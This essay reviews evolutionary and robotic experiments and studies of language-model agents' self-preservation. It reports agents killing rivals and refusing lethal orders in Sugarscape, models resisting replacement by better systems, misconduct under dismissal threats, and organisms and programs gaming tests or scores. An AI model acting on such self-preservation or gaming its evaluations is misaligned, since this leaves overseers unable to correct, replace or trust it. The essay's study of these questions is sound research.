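The mazes became more complex and the networks continued to solve them, although neither rule required difficult mazes or unusual solutions. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes. This is probably because a maze with an extra wall can still reproduce if some network solves it, and so can that network. A maze that no network can solve leaves no offspring, which keeps the mazes from becoming too hard for the networks. In later work, Brant let the mazes grow without a fixed limit and applied the method to simulated robots, whose bodies and controllers evolved together.

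*Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (2023) reports that predators evolved to catch prey more effectively, but it found no similar evidence of improvement in the prey. The researchers suspect that the prey's criterion for reproduction was the cause, and they suggest basing it on explicit behaviour in future. They describe their result as open-ended evolution, but improvement in only one of the two populations is weak evidence for that.

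### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some AI researchers have applied ideas from open-ended evolution to coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit software. One such system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that the Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes in practice instead of proving that they will help.

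*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of agents:

1. The software chooses a parent from the archive. A higher score on coding tasks makes an agent more likely to be chosen, and having many offspring already makes it less likely.
2. The parent edits its own code to produce a new agent.
3. The software tests the new agent on coding tasks.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the software discards it.

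In results from 2025, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages. The language model inside the agents stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the code around it.

The last step in the loop is a minimal criterion, but benchmark scores determine which agents are most likely to reproduce. The designers wanted agents that program better, and survival alone would not have favoured programming, just as it did not favour logic in Avida. Agents in the archive also don't compete for memory or risk deletion, so competition for survival can't replace the score. Because an agent improves itself by editing code, its coding score also gives some indication of how well it will improve itself.

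That indication is imperfect, since an agent with a low score can have excellent descendants. The archive helps by keeping weaker agents as possible parents. EQU similarly emerged from an organism whose fitness had just fallen by half. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides evolution with a measure based on an agent's clade, which is the agent and all its descendants.

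### How much control did each method leave?

| What decides which variants reproduce | What evolved | What the experimenter controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and copying, in Tierra and Evita | Faster copying and, in Tierra, parasites and defences against them | The rules of the world, but not which abilities would be useful |
| Survival and copying, with rewards for listed tasks, in Avida | Complex logic, up to the end of the list | Which abilities earned a reward, but not how organisms performed them |
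| A minimal criterion, in Chromaria and the mazes | A growing variety of behaviour in limited runs | The minimum standard, but not what evolved beyond it |
| Benchmark scores, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | Better coding agents | The direction of change, as far as the benchmark measured it |

A more specific criterion gives the experimenter more influence over what evolves, but it also narrows the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which produced the most useful results, uses a fitness function. As with GenProg's tests, a program can raise its score without getting better at the task. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also cannot change how the system maintains the archive or chooses parents, which its designers leave to future work. Newer systems such as Hyperagents let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, so less of the process is fixed.

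A minimal criterion gives weaker control because evolution can go in any direction the criterion allows. Ofria's culling test was in effect a minimal criterion, and his organisms could pass it by behaving differently during the test. Chromarians cannot do this because they pass by taking root in the world where they live, with no separate test to recognise.

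## What happens when robots must find their own energy?

A robot stops when its battery runs flat, without needing a rule to delete it as a digital organism does. Since 1949, researchers have tried to build robots that recharge themselves. In most cases a designer built in the recharging behaviour, but in one well-studied experiment it evolved, even though the fitness function included no term for it.

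### Grey Walter's tortoises

The neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built the first two of these robots, Elmer and Elsie, at his home in Bristol and was showing them to the press by December 1949. He suspected that complex behaviour depends more on how nerve cells are connected than on how many there are, so he gave each "tortoise" the equivalent of two nerve cells, each an amplifying valve. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* uses Walter's notes and circuit diagrams to reconstruct how the tortoises worked.

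A light sensor turned with the steered front wheel, so it always faced the way the tortoise was moving. The tortoise had three responses to light:

- In the dark, the wheel kept turning and the tortoise explored in loops at half speed.
- In moderate light, the second valve switched off the steering, and the tortoise drove towards the light at full speed.
- In bright light, the first valve switched the steering back on, and the tortoise veered away.

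A tortoise could recharge only when its third response, turning away from bright light, failed. Walter put a charger and a 20-watt lamp inside a hutch. With a fresh battery, a tortoise would turn away from the lamp. As the battery ran down, the valves amplified less, so the same lamp would no longer trigger the turn and the tortoise would drive into the hutch. The charger would stop the tortoise's motors until the battery was full, and the lamp would then repel the tortoise again.

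The tortoise had no sensor to measure its battery's charge. The weakening battery directly changed how the tortoise responded to light, so the circuit didn't need to compare the charge with a safe level.

Holland found no record that the tortoises' whole feeding cycle ever worked, though popular accounts often say that they fed themselves. A newsreel shows Elsie heading straight for her hutch, but he thinks someone had almost certainly disabled her steering for the shot. Walter wrote that most tortoises, left alone, "would perish by the wayside". After the lamp set fire to the hutch, the replacement hutch had a lamp but no charger. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a hobbyist's explanation of the circuit, reports that the low-battery effect did not appear in a restored tortoise or in modern replicas, though it may only need fine adjustment. Photographs show Elsie finding her way into the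 lit hutch, so there is good evidence of light-seeking but very little of self-maintenance.

### Robots that shared a power supply

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Luc Steels and the biologist David McFarland devised an "ecosystem" for robots at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Constructor University's *The Basic Ecosystem* describes its charging station, which had a bright white light on top to guide the robots towards it as they avoided obstacles. Lamps inside boxes in the arena drew on the same power supply as the station.

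The lamps made the robots work for their energy. When a robot pushed against a box, the box's lamp went out and more power reached the station, but after a while the lamp came back on. According to a first-person account in Cabinet, an arts magazine, the robots couldn't recharge without pushing the boxes, because the lamps left too little energy for them. The experimenters could adjust how much power the boxes consumed.

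In an article for the Ars Electronica festival's catalogue, Steels calls the lamps parasites. He explains that the robots competed for the charging station, but that his team set up the experiment so that no robot could survive alone. Each robot needed the others to keep working, but also competed with them for the energy their work released. A robot that only charged would benefit from its neighbours' work, but if every robot did this, the lamps would take the power the robots needed.

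Survival in this arena depended on behaviour, as it did in Tierra, but the basic ecosystem had no selection. The researchers supplied the robots' basic reactions, and a robot that charged successfully did not leave copies of its program.

### A robot that evolved to recharge

Floreano and Mondada added the copying in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996). They used a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot that was 55 millimetres across and weighed 70 grams. Eight infrared sensors detected nearby objects, and two of them also measured ambient light. Another sensor underneath detected whether the floor was dark.

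The robot operated in a walled arena of 40 by 45 centimetres in a dark room. A small tower of lamps stood in one corner, above a charging area where the floor was painted black. The battery and the sensor that measured its remaining charge were both simulated. A full battery lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and refilled at once when the robot crossed the charging area. With the robot's real battery, which took half an hour to charge, the experiment would have lasted about six years instead of ten days.

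A small neural network controlled the wheels. It had 12 inputs, five intermediate nodes and two outputs, and the intermediate nodes also received their own previous activity, which gave the network a short memory. Evolution worked on the 102 numbers that set its connections and thresholds:

1. The software tested 100 networks one after another in the same robot. Each started with a full battery.
2. A network's turn ended when its battery ran out, or after 150 steps.
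3. Networks with higher scores left more copies. The software sometimes swapped parts between copies and changed their numbers at random.
4. The new networks replaced the old ones, and the cycle repeated for 240 generations.

The networks did not learn during their turns, so any improvement had to come from selection.

At each step, the robot earned

$$\Phi=V(1-i)$$

where $V$ is the average speed of its wheels and $i$ is the reading of its most active proximity sensor, both between 0 and 1. The formula rewards moving fast and staying away from walls. It doesn't mention the battery, the light or the charging area, and the robot earned nothing while it was on the black patch. A robot could do fairly well just by spinning in the middle of the arena.

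Recharging paid because the score was a total over the robot's life. If a robot lasted $T$ steps, its score was

$$F=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{t=1}^{T}V_t(1-i_t)$$

with steps on the patch counting as zero. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot earns 0.6 on every other step. If it never recharges, it lasts 50 steps and scores 0.20. If it recharges twice and spends two steps on the patch each time, it earns on 146 steps and scores 0.58.

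The result would change if the software divided the points by the number of steps the robot lived instead of by 150. The robot that never recharged would then score 0.60 and the one that recharged would still score 0.58, so selection would slightly favour letting the battery die. A formula that seems to concern only speed and walls can therefore reward or discourage survival, depending on how the experimenter averages the points.

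### What the evolved robot did

Floreano and Mondada tested the best network of the last generation in detail. The robot it controlled drove around the arena at nearly full speed, turned at the walls, and returned to the charging area with less than two seconds of power left. It then turned round and left almost immediately. When they started the robot from four places equally far from the charging area, it avoided the area if its battery was full and drove straight there if the battery was nearly empty.

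The robot used the lamps to find its way. When the researchers switched them off, it moved normally at first, but spent its last 18 steps circling in the middle of the arena, probably searching for the light.

One of the five intermediate nodes appeared to track both charge and position. While the robot moved freely, the node's activity stayed low, apart from brief changes after turns. When the battery reached a critical level, the activity rose until the robot reached the charging area. When the researchers held the network's short memory constant and placed the robot at regular points across the arena, the node's activity varied with the robot's location and the direction it faced, in patterns that formed a rough map. They compare the node to cells in a rat's brain that respond to particular places or head directions, though they say the similarity is only functional.

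These two roles showed up in different tests. When the researchers measured the map, the node's activity was almost the same with a full or an empty battery. They could see it respond to falling charge only while the robot was moving. They did not report disabling this node alone, so the evidence that it controlled the return is mostly correlational. Cutting all the feedback connections left the robot unable to navigate properly, which shows only that the network needed those connections.

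This experiment gives better evidence of how an agent works internally than any of the digital organisms did. The robot had an internal signal related to its remaining energy, and its choice of route depended on that energy level. Floreano and Mondada describe finding the charger and returning in time as "sub-goals created by the agent itself". That description is reasonable if a sub-goal is a state the robot reliably works towards because reaching it raises its score. The experiment does not show a self-preservation goal in the stronger sense, which would require the robot to represent its own future. The network could have followed a rule such as "when charge is low, approach the light". The researchers had also supplied the battery reading as an input, so the robot only had to evolve a use for it.

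Staying charged let the robots earn more points for moving. Similarly, a designer who rewards an AI system only for a task may still get behaviour that keeps the system running, if it earns more reward by running longer. In this experiment, surviving beyond 150 steps could not add to the score.

A second run in the same kind of arena reached a similar standard in 150 generations. But when the researchers put small obstacles in the arena from the start, the robot never learned to recharge regularly. When they added obstacles only after recharging had evolved, the best robots could reach the charger from only a few starting positions, even after almost 1,000 hours.

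### Designed, learned and evolved charging

In a follow-up, *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, Floreano changed the arena after the robot had evolved. He first stopped the black patch from refilling the battery. The robot drove to the patch as usual and moved about on it until its energy ran out. He then restored the patch's charging but moved the light to another corner. The robot went to the light and searched there until its battery was empty, although the working patch was still in the original corner.

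The robot could not correct its behaviour within its own life when the light no longer marked the charger, but the population could adapt over generations. Floreano restarted evolution with the light in each of the three other corners. Even in the slowest cases, the best robots recovered their old performance within 20 generations, less than a tenth of the original 240. He thinks this was possible because the population still contained many different networks, including some that had done poorly in the first arena but suited the new one.

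The experiment suggests a way to distinguish three kinds of charging behaviour that can look identical:

| Origin of the behaviour | What people supply | What happens if the light no longer marks the charger |
|---|---|---|
| Designed, as in Walter's tortoises | The response itself | The robot keeps going to the light until someone redesigns it |
| Learned | A way of learning, and usually a reward | The same robot can find a new route, if it has time |
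| Evolved, as in the Khepera | Variation, copying and a condition that makes charging useful | The robot keeps going to the light, but later generations can change |

One way to produce learned charging is homeostatic reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for bringing an internal quantity closer to a target. If $h_t$ is the battery level at time $t$ and $h^*$ is the target, a simple version of the reward is

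$$r_t=|h^*-h_t|-|h^*-h_{t+1}|$$

If the target is a charge of 100 per cent, an agent earns 30 points for going from 20 to 50 per cent and loses 10 for falling from 50 to 40 per cent. The designer decides that charge is good, and the agent learns how to get it. Floreano and Mondada's formula didn't reward charge directly, but the total score depended on charge, which had much the same effect.

The three kinds can also occur together. Floreano and Mondada thought that learning during a robot's lifetime would help evolution cope with harsher arenas, because selection could then favour robots that adjusted to a new layout. In that case the ability to learn would have evolved, and each robot would use it to learn where the charger was.

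### Robots that digest their food

The Khepera's energy was simulated. In Bristol, Ioannis Ieropoulos, Chris Melhuish and John Greenman built the EcoBots, which got real energy from microbial fuel cells, where bacteria break down food and release electrons that flow through a circuit to the other side of the cell. EcoBot-II used dead flies as fuel and moved towards light. EcoBot-III could take in food and water by itself and expel its waste.

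Microbial fuel cells produce far too little power to run an ordinary motor continuously, so the EcoBots stored charge in capacitors, moved in a short burst when they had enough, and then waited while the capacitors recharged. This pattern resembles the sleep cycles that evolved in Avida, but engineers designed it, and the robots did not reproduce.

A robot can thus depend on food without behaving in a way that secures it. EcoBot-II would have stopped if nobody had fed it. Even a robot with a real metabolism needs a designer, learning or selection to supply the behaviour that keeps it running.

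### When a controller survives only by spreading

Floreano and Mondada suggested removing their fitness function altogether and copying the robots that lived longest. Embodied evolution goes some way towards this by letting evolution take place among robots as they operate, without a central computer that ranks them. Nicolas Bredeche and Jean-Marc Montanier's algorithm mEDEA, which they introduced in 2010, leaves selection entirely to the robots' encounters:

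1. Each robot runs a controller set by its genome, a list of numbers, and broadcasts the genome to any robot that comes close enough.
2. Each robot stores the genomes it receives.
3. After a fixed time, it deletes its own genome, picks one of the stored genomes at random, mutates it and starts to use it.
4. A robot that has received no genomes stays inactive until another robot passes one on.

In this cycle, a genome spreads if its behaviour brings its robot near many others, since each encounter gives it another chance to be picked. No step compares how well the genomes perform. A robot keeps its body when its controller is replaced, but a genome always loses its current body and can persist only through copies in other robots. In Dawkins's terms, the genome is the replicator, and each body is a vehicle for one genome after another.

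Bredeche and Montanier ran mEDEA in simulation and on 20 small physical robots. In simulations where robots had to collect energy to stay active, populations evolved to harvest it, because a robot without energy could not travel and meet others. Energy was again a means to an end, but here it helped a genome spread rather than helping a robot earn points.

A robot's need for energy can conflict with its need to meet other robots. A robot that waits beside an isolated energy source may never run out of power, but if it meets no other robots, its genome disappears at the end of its turn, whereas one that uses up its energy after meeting ten others may leave several copies of its genome. If energy sources attract many robots, the conflict disappears, since staying near food also brings a robot close to others.

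### Artificial Id

The independent researcher Yakov Shkolnikov wants to give AI agents a drive that arises in a similar way. The software around a language model now usually specifies when an agent should start, retry or stop. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes a separate component, the "id", that would influence which activities the agent continues, stops or changes. A language model, the "ego", would work out how to carry out those activities. Shkolnikov borrows the names from psychoanalysis only to distinguish these two roles.

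He has built a simulated creature in a virtual Petri dish with a source of food, not this combination. In the versions that used sensors, the controller had only 20 adjustable numbers, far too few for general reasoning. It could sense the direction and strength of signals from its surroundings. A hand-written command also pushed the creature weakly towards an estimate of where the food was.

Each controller had a limited lifetime, measured by a clock that ran 20 times more slowly near food. When the time ran out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller took over the same body, which kept its position and speed. Controllers that kept the body near food therefore lasted longer and had more chances to be copied. Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages in parallel for 100 controller lifetimes, and repeated each condition with three random starting points.

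In the first world, evolution produced an easy but inferior solution. The controllers ignored their sensors and pushed backwards almost constantly. This kept the creature too slow to change its heading and, together with the hand-written command, held it just inside the food region. A steering controller that Shkolnikov wrote himself did better.

He then let the estimate go out of date, so that a constant push would no longer work well. In this second world, the controllers evolved to use the food signal. In further tests, he swapped the left and right food signals or moved the food to a different source halfway through the run. The table shows the share of time that creatures spent near food at the end:

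| Test | Populations that kept evolving | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date estimate | 68%, 74% and 86% | 40.5% for the best constant push, 67.4% for a hand-written steering controller |
| Food signals swapped | Above 40.5% in all three runs | Below 1% for populations that had stopped evolving |
| Food moved to another source | 80%, 54% and 72% | 43%, 17% and 20% for populations that had stopped evolving |

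These results agree with Floreano's. A population can replace a response that has become harmful, while a fixed controller keeps using it. Each condition had only three runs, so the exact percentages are not reliable, but the gap after the signals were swapped is large enough to hold without them.

Shkolnikov emphasises that the controllers received no reward or behavioural objective, but he acknowledges that unequal lifetimes act as a fitness criterion for the population. His experiment therefore uses implicit fitness, as Tierra does. It supports his claim that useful control can evolve without general reasoning. It gives much less support to the idea that an evolved controller could direct a language model, because moving towards food is very different from deciding whether an agent should abandon a project or begin another.

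The rest of Shkolnikov's design is a proposal to train a larger id in many different environments and surround the whole agent with controls that the id cannot change, including limits on its permissions. He lists nine risks and says that his experiment demonstrates two of them, unintended strategies and behaviour that changes during operation. A third, the gradual loss of alignment as an agent adapts, follows from the mechanism but is untested. The other six, including copies that keep running after someone shuts down a single instance, are also untested.

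He also says the results do not establish self-preservation by any individual controller. Unlike the Khepera, a controller could not sense how much of its lifetime remained, so it could not change its behaviour as its time ran out.

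## Do language-model agents protect themselves when they can die?

A language model can reason far more generally than Shkolnikov's controllers, and it has learned from human writing, much of which concerns staying alive. In two recent experiments, researchers put language-model agents in worlds where they could run out of resources and disappear. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) told their agents that they could die and recorded how the agents behaved. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) told their agents nothing about failure and let bankruptcies change the population.

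| | Masumori and Ikegami | Pilgrim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Claude Sonnet 4.6 only |
| What ends an agent | Running out of energy, or an attack | A balance below zero |
| Does the agent know this? | Yes, from its prompt | No |
| Heritable differences between agents | None | The system prompt |
| What replaces a lost agent | Nothing, in the main survival tests | An agent with an altered copy of a profitable agent's prompt |

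### Killing, sharing and refusing to die

Masumori and Ikegami based their world on Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents following simple rules compete for food on a grid. In their version, a language model chose each agent's actions. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and producing an offspring used 150. A piece of food provided 50. Agents could see only nearby cells and remembered only the last three steps. They could give energy to a neighbour, or kill it and take its energy.

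The prompt contained no goal, but it included the sentence "If your energy drops below zero, you die and are removed from the world" and listed "attack and kill" among the possible actions. At every step, the agent was also asked to describe its "thoughts and feelings".

When food was plentiful, agents running GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially for 200 steps. To test behaviour under extreme scarcity, the researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In another test, they ordered a single agent to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. The route was either safe or blocked by poison. When it was blocked, the prompt warned that an agent stepping on the poison would "die soon".

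| Model | Trials with an attack | The same, with a "game" sentence added | Trials with sharing | Obeyed on the safe route | Obeyed on the lethal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 33% |
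| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but each entry in their table probably rests on six, because every percentage is a multiple of one sixth and the standard deviations they report for sharing fit six trials exactly. GPT-4o's 83 per cent would then be five attacks in six trials. Masumori and Ikegami describe attack rates of over 80 per cent "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level, and five of the eight models never attacked. Those five included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the table does not support their statement that larger models are more aggressive.

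The evidence for the refusals is stronger. Three models each went from obeying in all six trials to only two when the route was lethal, and chance is unlikely to explain the same drop in all three. Three others obeyed every time. Across all eight models, obedience fell from 45 of 48 trials to 31.

Only GPT-4o clearly both killed and refused to die, though a single survival drive might be expected to produce both behaviors in the same models. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always obeyed the lethal order. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually gave energy away, yet refused the lethal route in four of six trials. Haiku might have a survival drive that its training against harming others held back, but that does not explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior.

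### A drive, an imitation or a reading of the prompt?

All of this is self-preserving behaviour, which doesn't establish that the models have an internal goal of surviving. At least three things could produce it. The models might have a drive to continue existing, they might be imitating what people write about danger, or they might be working out what the prompt's writer wants from them.

Masumori and Ikegami favour the explanation that models pick up reasoning about survival by learning to predict human writing, which is full of it. In places they call the result a "genuine" survival instinct, but they leave open whether the models have formed goals or are matching patterns. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) rejects the idea of an instinct and interprets self-preservation language as recombined human talk about survival. In its tests, longer prompts produced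 more of this language in 10 of 12 models, and restrictive prompts reduced it in most of them.

But a tendency learned by imitating text isn't necessarily superficial, because it can carry over to new situations. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on written answers that presented the model's continued operation as worth protecting, because a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The training carried over to 36 test conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar threats. In one, the model argued clearly for its own continuation, though it didn't refuse or deceive anyone. The models learned this tendency from the written answers, without being selected for survival.

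The prompt alone could also explain much of the agents' behavior on the grid. It described energy, death, food and killing, and gave the agent nothing else to do, so a person given the same text would probably assume the goal was to stay alive. On the poisoned route, turning back might even be an attempt to carry out the order, because a dead agent cannot collect treasure. The models that always obeyed had an average progress of 6.7 on that route and between 12.7 and 14 on the safe one, so they may have died before reaching the treasure.

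GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, but in only one of six when the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" was added. The researchers suggest that the attacks without the sentence therefore reflected a real instinct and not game-playing. The drop fits the other explanations at least as well, since a model that imitates stories or tries to guess what is wanted should also respond to being told it is in a game. With six trials in each condition, a gap that large would occur about 8 per cent of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

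Prompts can also affect whether agents treat one another as rivals. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a prompt stressed personal survival and reproduction but did not tell agents to attack other selfish agents. One agent concluded that another of its own type was its most dangerous rival and attacked it repeatedly, although the other never fought back.

Attack rates alone are weak evidence of why agents attack. In a different resource game, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) found that agents following fixed rules could match the overall attack rates of language-model agents, but not the way the language models' behaviour changed with the prompt. Experiments that change the prompt are therefore more informative than attack counts.

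Masumori and Ikegami tried replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and report similar behaviour. They kept the statement that agents die. Three further changes would do more to separate the explanations:

| Change | If the model has a drive to survive | If it imitates human writing | If it is working out what the prompt wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that an agent with no energy "receives no more turns", without words such as "die" | Attacks continue | Attacks fall | Attacks continue if lasting longer still seems to be the point |
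| Give the agent a goal that does not depend on its survival | Some attacks continue | Depends on the story the prompt suggests | Attacks fall |
| Let the model decide for another program, whose survival is at stake instead of its own | Attacks fall | Attacks continue | Attacks continue |

The last change is the most useful because only a drive for the model's own survival predicts a fall. The two agents would face the same danger as before, and only the model's stake in the outcome would change.

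### What newer models have done

No one appears to have published an exact replication of the Sugarscape study with newer models. The closest thing to the missing control is a test in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* by Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), who asked 23 models whether to replace an installed AI system with a slightly better one. Each model judged the same 1,000 pairs of test scores twice, once as the installed system and once as its proposed replacement. They measured self-preservation as the share of cases in which a model chose to keep the installed system when it was that system, but chose to replace it when it was the proposed replacement.

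Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40 per cent. A version of Grok 4 Fast scored highest, at 77.7 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, at 3.5 per cent. Models also judged the pairs as outsiders with no role. These verdicts generally agreed with the ones models gave as the replacement, but much less with the ones the most biased models gave as the installed system. Ordinary caution about switching software therefore does not explain the whole bias.

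Role-play might still explain the result, because a model that speaks for the installed system may defend it as a lawyer defends a client. The outsider had no such role, so the comparison cannot separate loyalty to a role from concern for oneself. Testing a model assigned to defend some other installed system would help separate them. Instructions also had a large effect. When the researchers told one model, Qwen3-30B, to accept replacement, its score fell from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent. A low score doesn't necessarily show good judgement either, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by systems with worse results.

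In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small models lost energy for every token (fragment of text) they generated and earned it by answering exam questions. An agent that ran out of energy stopped until another agent donated some. The researchers kept this threat in place while varying the goal, telling all the agents to stay active and to maximise either their own energy or the group's.

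In the main experiment, agents given the individual goal never donated. When given the group goal, one of them spent 29 per cent of its actions donating, and it ran out of energy in two of its five runs, which had never happened to it before. In a version where agents could ruin a job for everyone while losing little themselves, only one model did, four times in all. These agents mostly did what their stated goal implied, even when it endangered them. But they were small models that knew a donation could revive them, so the result might not hold for larger models facing permanent deletion.

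In *OpenLife* (2026), Masumori, Doi and colleagues later tried to make survival depend on real money. Six agents, most of them running 2026 models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, operated on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Every call to a model reduced an agent's budget, and running out counted as death. No agent earned enough to keep going, so the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. The first money any agent earned by itself was $5, from a stranger who bought a book of its essays.

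The agents became much more active without prompting from others, but only after Masumori and colleagues had removed a standard instruction not to pursue self-preservation and described the agents as artificial life. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the behaviour came from the new wording and how much emerged by itself.

Some newer agents neglected their own survival when the company Emergence AI put models in charge of simulated towns. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini's town recorded two crimes but lasted only seven days, because its agents failed to prioritise staying alive. Gemini 3 Flash's town had 683 crimes in 15 days. According to Asia Business Daily's *Claude Achieves Full Survival and Zero Crime*, all the Claude agents survived and committed no crimes, while Grok's society collapsed in about four days. A handful of towns is too few to rank the models,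 but the GPT-5-mini result is evidence against the idea that training on human text reliably makes agents look after themselves.

One study, *Survive at All Costs* (2026), examined the internal activity of models. It gave an agent a job at a company and threatened to dismiss it if the company's losses continued. The study links the resulting misconduct to a self-preservation "persona vector", a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Claims about a model's goals need internal evidence, but a model playing a frightened employee might show the same pattern. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises a similar doubt about two other studies, one of which tested 16 models facing shutdown. It rates their evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive and concludes that role-play and instruction-following could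 still explain the results.

### A market whose rules the agents never learned

Pilgrim and colleagues removed the problem of interpreting the prompt by keeping the danger out of it. Their experiment was meant to supply evidence for the dispute over whether AI systems could evolve in harmful ways, and it works as follows:

1. A run starts with 20 agents. They all use the same model and differ only in their system prompts, which are reworded versions of a short instruction to answer arithmetic questions.
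2. In each round, every agent gets the same question, such as $(60494\times65125)-(15306\times43936)$, and has to work it out without a calculator.
3. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer. In one market, it pays a fine of 500 if the answer is wrong. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing but every token it writes costs 1 unit.
4. The software removes any agent whose balance falls below zero. It picks a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round, has the language model rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation", and gives the result to a new agent.

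Each run lasted 25 rounds, and the researchers did ten runs for each market. They did another ten with no money, in which the software removed two random agents per round and copied random survivors. This neutral control shows how rewriting changes prompts when success doesn't affect which agents survive or are copied.

If an agent answers correctly a share $a$ of the time and writes $t$ tokens per answer, its average profit per round is

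$$100-500(1-a)\ \text{ with fines},\qquad 100-t\ \text{ with token charges}$$

To avoid losing money, an agent must get at least 80 per cent of its answers right in the first market, or write no more than 100 tokens in the second. The first agents averaged about 37 per cent correct and 310 tokens, so a typical one was heading for bankruptcy in either market.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens, first and last round | Founding lineages left at the end | Share of agents in the largest lineage |
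|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Selection accounts for only part of the rise to 94 per cent, since accuracy also rose in the neutral runs. With only ten runs, that rise could be chance, but the model may also tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. Accuracy with fines still ended significantly above the neutral level, but the increase in token use was not significantly larger than in the neutral runs. Rewriting probably had a smaller effect in the market with fines, which replaced an average of only 0.74 agents per round, compared with two in the neutral runs.

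The token market provides the clearer evidence. It replaced almost exactly as many agents as the neutral control, but accuracy fell to 10 per cent instead of rising. Selection was strong enough to reverse any tendency towards longer answers. In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. The populations had still not fully adapted, because an agent writing 160 tokens per answer would lose 60 units a round.

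### Why accuracy collapsed

Accuracy fell because it was linked to token use. The token market did not penalize errors, so selection did not act on accuracy directly. But working through a sum step by step takes more tokens and produces more correct answers, so selection for using fewer tokens also reduced accuracy. Biologists call two characteristics correlated traits when a shared cause makes them change together, so that selection on one also changes the other.

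Quantitative genetics has a simple equation for this. If selection acts only on token use, and changes its average by $\Delta t$, the expected change in accuracy is

$$\Delta a=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}\,\Delta t$$

where the covariance and variance refer to the heritable differences between agents. With no covariance, accuracy would have stayed where it was. The equation assumes a straight-line relationship, so it is only a rough guide for large changes.

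Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, and it was about as strong in the neutral runs as in either market. Pilgrim and colleagues conclude that the link comes from the model rather than from selection. They already knew about the link and chose arithmetic partly for that reason, so the experiment does not show how easily anyone could predict a less familiar one. If self-preserving behaviour were tied to some useful trait, such as persistence at a task, selecting for that trait could increase both. Nobody in these studies measured whether such a link exists.

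The evolved prompts are in ordinary English, so the inherited differences are easy to read. Late in the runs with fines, they contained phrases such as "rigorous mathematics assistant" and "Double-check your calculations". In the token market, they contained "silent calculator", "Silence is mandatory" and "Do not write a single word". These last phrases tell agents to stop showing their work, which leads to errors, but none of the published fragments tell agents to save money or give wrong answers.

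### Selection without a wish to survive

The researchers never told the agents how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and received no feedback, and the model that rewrote their prompts had no information about the market either. No agent could therefore have chosen silence in order to survive. An agent that answered in silence was following its instructions. Its silence was self-preserving behaviour because it kept the agent solvent for longer and made its prompt more likely to be copied. The behaviour arose because the market had removed other prompts, much as Ofria's organisms passed his test because the ones that failed it had left no offspring.

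Choosing parents by profit is close to using an explicit fitness function, and Pilgrim and colleagues accept the comparison with an evolutionary algorithm. They used only one model, and they adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds after a pilot. The experiment shows that selection can change agents' behaviour under these conditions, but not how common such conditions are in real markets.

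The Sugarscape study found self-preserving behaviour even though the experiment involved no selection. All the agents in a run had the same model and system prompt, so the cause of some agents killing or refusing an order was the model's training or the wording of the prompt. In the market study, selection occurred without a self-preservation goal. Neither study tested whether selection can produce such a goal in agents that know they can die.

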